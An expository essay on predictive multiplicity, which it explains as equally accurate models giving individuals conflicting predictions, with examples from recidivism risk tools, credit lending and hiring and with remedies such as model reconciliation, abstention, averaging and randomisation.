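Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure disagreement about one person. Self-consistency is the probability that two models agree about that person when we draw both at random from those that the same training process could produce. If *B*₁ out of *B* models predict the outcome and *B*₀ don't, the estimate is

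1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / [*B*(*B* − 1)].

With 100 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and just under 0.5 if they split evenly. The measure doesn't depend on what the person actually does, so someone every model is wrong about still has a self-consistency of 1.

### The early experiments

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight datasets on reoffending and court appearances in the United States. For each dataset, they used an optimisation method that searches all linear models, rather than comparing the few that ordinary software produces. With a tolerance of one percentage point, between 4% and 53% of people had conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. For rearrest in the COMPAS data, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. They found only 10% and 7% when they instead trained 1,100 models by varying the settings of ordinary logistic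 regression, so a quick check of this kind can reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out.

Multiplicity can also affect one group more than another. In predicting violent crime from COMPAS data, 72.9% of African-American defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. Adding a fairness criterion may not narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues chose among the rearrest models by the accuracy gap between African-American and other defendants, 102 models were still within 1% of the best.

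Ambiguity counts a person even if only one unusual model disagrees. Cooper and colleagues instead measured how often ordinary models disagree. They drew 101 random samples, with replacement, from the same COMPAS training records and trained a random forest, a common type of model, on each. Self-consistency, the probability that two such models agree about a person, was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test data. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their predictions were effectively coin tosses. These figures were almost identical across racial groups, and the average gaps in error rates were small, so comparing the groups' rates would have revealed little of the problem.

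Cooper and colleagues also found that on most of the standard datasets, the gaps between groups nearly vanished when they averaged over many models, although the gaps varied widely from one model to another. This casts doubt on studies that compare only a handful of models. It doesn't undo ProPublica's finding, which concerned the scores defendants received from one tool that courts used, not an average over the tools its makers might have built.

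### Whether fairness corrections make things worse

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some models out. They trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random steps in training), and then applied existing methods for equalising error rates to each one.

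In one task, predicting students' performance, the uncorrected models mostly agreed. After correction, they agreed on roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin toss. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, correction reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. Two of the correction methods made scores steadier for half of the students and much less steady for the other half. A third produced models that agreed on 90% of students, so the harm depends on the method.

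The running example has a similar problem. Only one rule, the baseline, makes the fewest errors, but many rules tie for most accurate under positive-rate parity. They lend to ten of the 30 people in A with thin files, and there are about 30 million ways to choose those ten. Every choice has the same acceptance rates and expected number of errors. Long and colleagues give an example with a single cutoff. The best cutoff is unique until a limit on the gap between groups excludes it, which leaves two equally good cutoffs, one on either side of it.

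They also prove that equal error rates place almost no limit on disagreement. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a separate tenth of every group and right about everyone else. Each model would have a 10% error rate in every group, yet every person would get a wrong decision from one of them. The proof shows only that such a set of models could exist. A lender that had one would have no reason to rely on a single model, because a majority vote of the ten would be right about everyone.

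### What newer studies add

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same problem in medicine, where small variations in training changed individual patients' predictions even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) extends the idea to language models, whose answers can change with the prompt's layout or the order of the answer options.

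Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, which has informed decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built simple points-based models in which an adverse fact can never lower a person's risk score. They then searched for models with small gaps in error rates between groups and found 78 that were about equally good.

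The test covered the 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff. The points given for the same facts varied widely between models, so the models weren't near-copies of each other.

Agreement could have been much lower. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about someone, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person, so overall agreement is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over people. For 78 models with an average error rate of 35%, about what Singh and Castillo's models had before the search for smaller gaps, the lowest possible agreement is 54%. Their models agreed more often than that because they mostly made the same mistakes.

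Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have narrowed the range of models, an effect that Long and colleagues looked for and didn't find. But the search didn't list every qualifying model, and adding more could only reduce the number of people on whom all the models agree. Even with these 78 models, the prediction for about 560 of the 1,881 people depended on which model was used.

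Different predictions also may not lead to different decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, points out that earlier studies generally didn't test whether differences between models affect the people who make the final decision.

### Whether a person has a true probability

If two models give Bob different chances of repaying, we might ask which one is right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that this question has an answer, because their work on multicalibration starts from "some true underlying probability" for each individual.

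The reference class problem makes that assumption hard to defend, because the rate we give a person depends on which set of people we place them in. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of Alice's chance of dying within a year, which changes depending on whether we consider her blood pressure, her job or her marital status. Considering everything about her doesn't help, because the set would then contain nobody else whose outcome we could count.

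*Does calibration mean what they say it means* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that the reference class problem affects important versions of every major interpretation of probability. The citing paper also argues that calibration doesn't solve the problem. If we knew the right reference class for each person, we could look up its rate and wouldn't need calibration to keep the meaning of scores consistent.

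Machine learning usually assigns each person a predicted probability and checks whether the predictions are right on average. Many different sets of predictions pass that check. For example, each of the 40 people in B with thin files might have a 30% chance of repaying, or 12 might be certain to repay and 28 certain to default. The bank's records would look the same in both cases, and no amount of repayment data would distinguish them unless the lender learned something new about the applicants.

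One response, from *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), is that probabilities depend on methods of prediction, which are useful when their predictions are calibrated as a set. On this view, Bob's chance of repaying exists only relative to a method of estimating it, so it isn't a fact about Bob himself. Some methods can still be better than others, because we can compare how well they predict.

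### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues use that comparison to show that two models that often disagree can't both be the best available. Suppose their predictions differ by more than ε for a share α of people. Model 1 predicts the higher chance for some of these people, and model 2 does for the rest. One of these two groups contains at least α/2 of the population. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average differs from the actual rate by at least ε/2.

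The set is large, so a lender can measure its actual rate and find out which model is wrong. The lender then shifts that model's predictions for the whole set by the average error. As with the corrections in multicalibration, this reduces the model's average squared error by the size of the set times the square of the shift, which is at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The lender compares the models again and repeats the process, which Roth and colleagues call Reconcile. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. They stop only when the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people.

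In the example with four types of people, one linear model is wrong only about people with the first fact alone, and another is wrong only about people with the second fact alone. The models disagree about exactly these two types, and everyone in both types has the outcome. With one correction to each model, the process makes both right about all 100 people. The corrected models are no longer linear, so a search among linear models couldn't find them. Roth and colleagues conclude that multiplicity arises when developers restrict themselves to one type of model. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) applies the method to five common datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, to choose among competing models and to reduce the disagreement between them.

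If two models agree, neither contains a large error that the other could have exposed, but their shared prediction can still be wrong. Two models that give all 40 people in B with thin files a 30% chance of repaying agree perfectly, even if 12 of those people were always certain to repay. Models that agree closely can also lead to different decisions. If one model gives Bob a 49% chance and the other 51%, only the second gets him the loan when the threshold is 1/2.

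The guarantee also leaves some people out. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree, and who gets no comfort from the models' agreement about everyone else. They answer that people like Kasey are few enough for an institution to refer them to a panel of experts or give them the more favourable prediction. More data can shrink the 1%, but halving it takes roughly eight times as much data.

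Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable" model, which anyone can challenge by naming a set of people for whom its average prediction is wrong. The developer must correct the model if the set and the error are both large enough. Bob can't use this procedure for himself alone, because he would have to find many other people like him whom the model underrates.

### Averaging, abstaining and drawing lots

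A developer can at least disclose the problem. Marx and colleagues recommend that developers report multiplicity as they do error rates. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that EU law already requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that multiplicity is a suitable measure of it. Disclosure would give Bob grounds for an appeal, but the lender would still have to decide how to handle his case.

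Averaging several models makes the answer depend less on chance. On the Brazilian data, Long and colleagues found that averages of 30 corrected models varied no more than the uncorrected models, and the gap between groups stayed small. But a steady answer can still be poorly supported. Cooper and colleagues point out that when models split almost evenly about someone, the majority vote depends on which models happened to be in the sample.

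They therefore let the combined model abstain when a person's self-consistency is below a chosen level (0.75 in their experiments). On census data about income, the error rate was 8% among the people it classified, compared with 17% for a single model, and would have been almost 40% among those it declined to classify. With random forests on COMPAS, almost half of the people were left without an answer. A stricter policy is to abstain whenever any competing model disagrees. The abstention rate then equals the ambiguity, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes, and would be 44% for Marx and colleagues' rearrest models. Officials would still have to decide these cases, and when tired they may be no more consistent than the models were.

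Singh and Castillo propose resolving doubt in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models gives. Compared with single models without adjustment for group gaps, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Using the lowest score gave better balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for people who reoffend and for those who don't) than averaging the models or picking one at random.

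Some of that success has little to do with multiplicity. The training data included recent reoffenders but not recent non-reoffenders, since nobody counts as a non-reoffender until five years after release. Models trained on such data are likely to overstate risk, and taking the lowest score offsets this. The policy's results also depend on how many models the developer collects, because each new model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

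The lender can treat the models as equals by picking model 1 or model 2 at random for each applicant. Ada, Alan, Bea and Bob then each have an even chance of a loan, and the expected number of errors doesn't change. Singh and Castillo object that the people affected often dislike such lotteries. Jain and Creel (2025) raise a deeper problem in *Allocation Multiplicity*. When there are more qualified people than places, many ways of allocating the places are equally good, but the available models may represent only some of them. Structural biases can lead every accurate model to rate the same qualified people as risky, in which case a lottery among the models gives those people no chance.

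### Refused everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose work Long and colleagues cite, question whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone. In their view, a lender that uses a poor model fails to serve its own interests, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. Refusing people because of their race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary. They are troubled when many lenders or employers shut out the same person, because exclusion on that scale does serious harm and needs a justification, which can't come from an arbitrary model.

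Their remedy is to vary the models, even if each one remains arbitrary. Suppose Bob applies to four lenders. If all four use model 1, they all refuse him. If each picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all four refuse him is 1/16. Bea, who was certain of a loan when every lender used model 1, still has a 15/16 chance of getting at least one.

This works only if the models disagree. Singh and Castillo's 78 models scored people in different ways, yet all of them agreed about most people. If lending models behaved similarly, most people whom one lender refused would be refused by others too. Agreement among models makes a refusal look less arbitrary, but it also makes a different decision harder to get elsewhere.

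The argument also changes when jobs are scarce, because sharing a ranking need not change how many people are hired. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that share one ranking of applicants and take turns hiring the best person still available. With three firms, one job each and five applicants, the first firm passes over the second-ranked applicant, but the second firm hires them. Two applicants end up without a job, as they would if each firm had its own ranking. Separate rankings would change who those two are, which matters most if a shared ranking keeps excluding members of the same race or sex. Interviews work differently because several firms can invite the same person. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), if every firm interviews the applicants with the highest shared scores, each applicant gets the same answer from all of them.

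*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real hiring data from pymetrics, whose algorithms screen job applicants for many employers. Among people who had applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. Similar models need not be the cause, since four employers who decided independently and each rejected 56% of applicants would produce the same rate. The study therefore compares the observed rate with the rate at which randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, are all rejected. It found that employers sharing a single model had a limited effect in these data, because very few people had applied to different employers who used the same one.

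Creel and Hellman's argument is about fields like lending and hiring, where nothing fixes the criteria in advance and a refused applicant can usually try somewhere else. A defendant can't switch courts to avoid an unfavorable model. For the quarter of people in the COMPAS data whose predictions were close to coin tosses, a single arbitrary decision could mean jail. That a court owes them no better reason than a random seed is much harder to accept than the same claim about a lender or employer.
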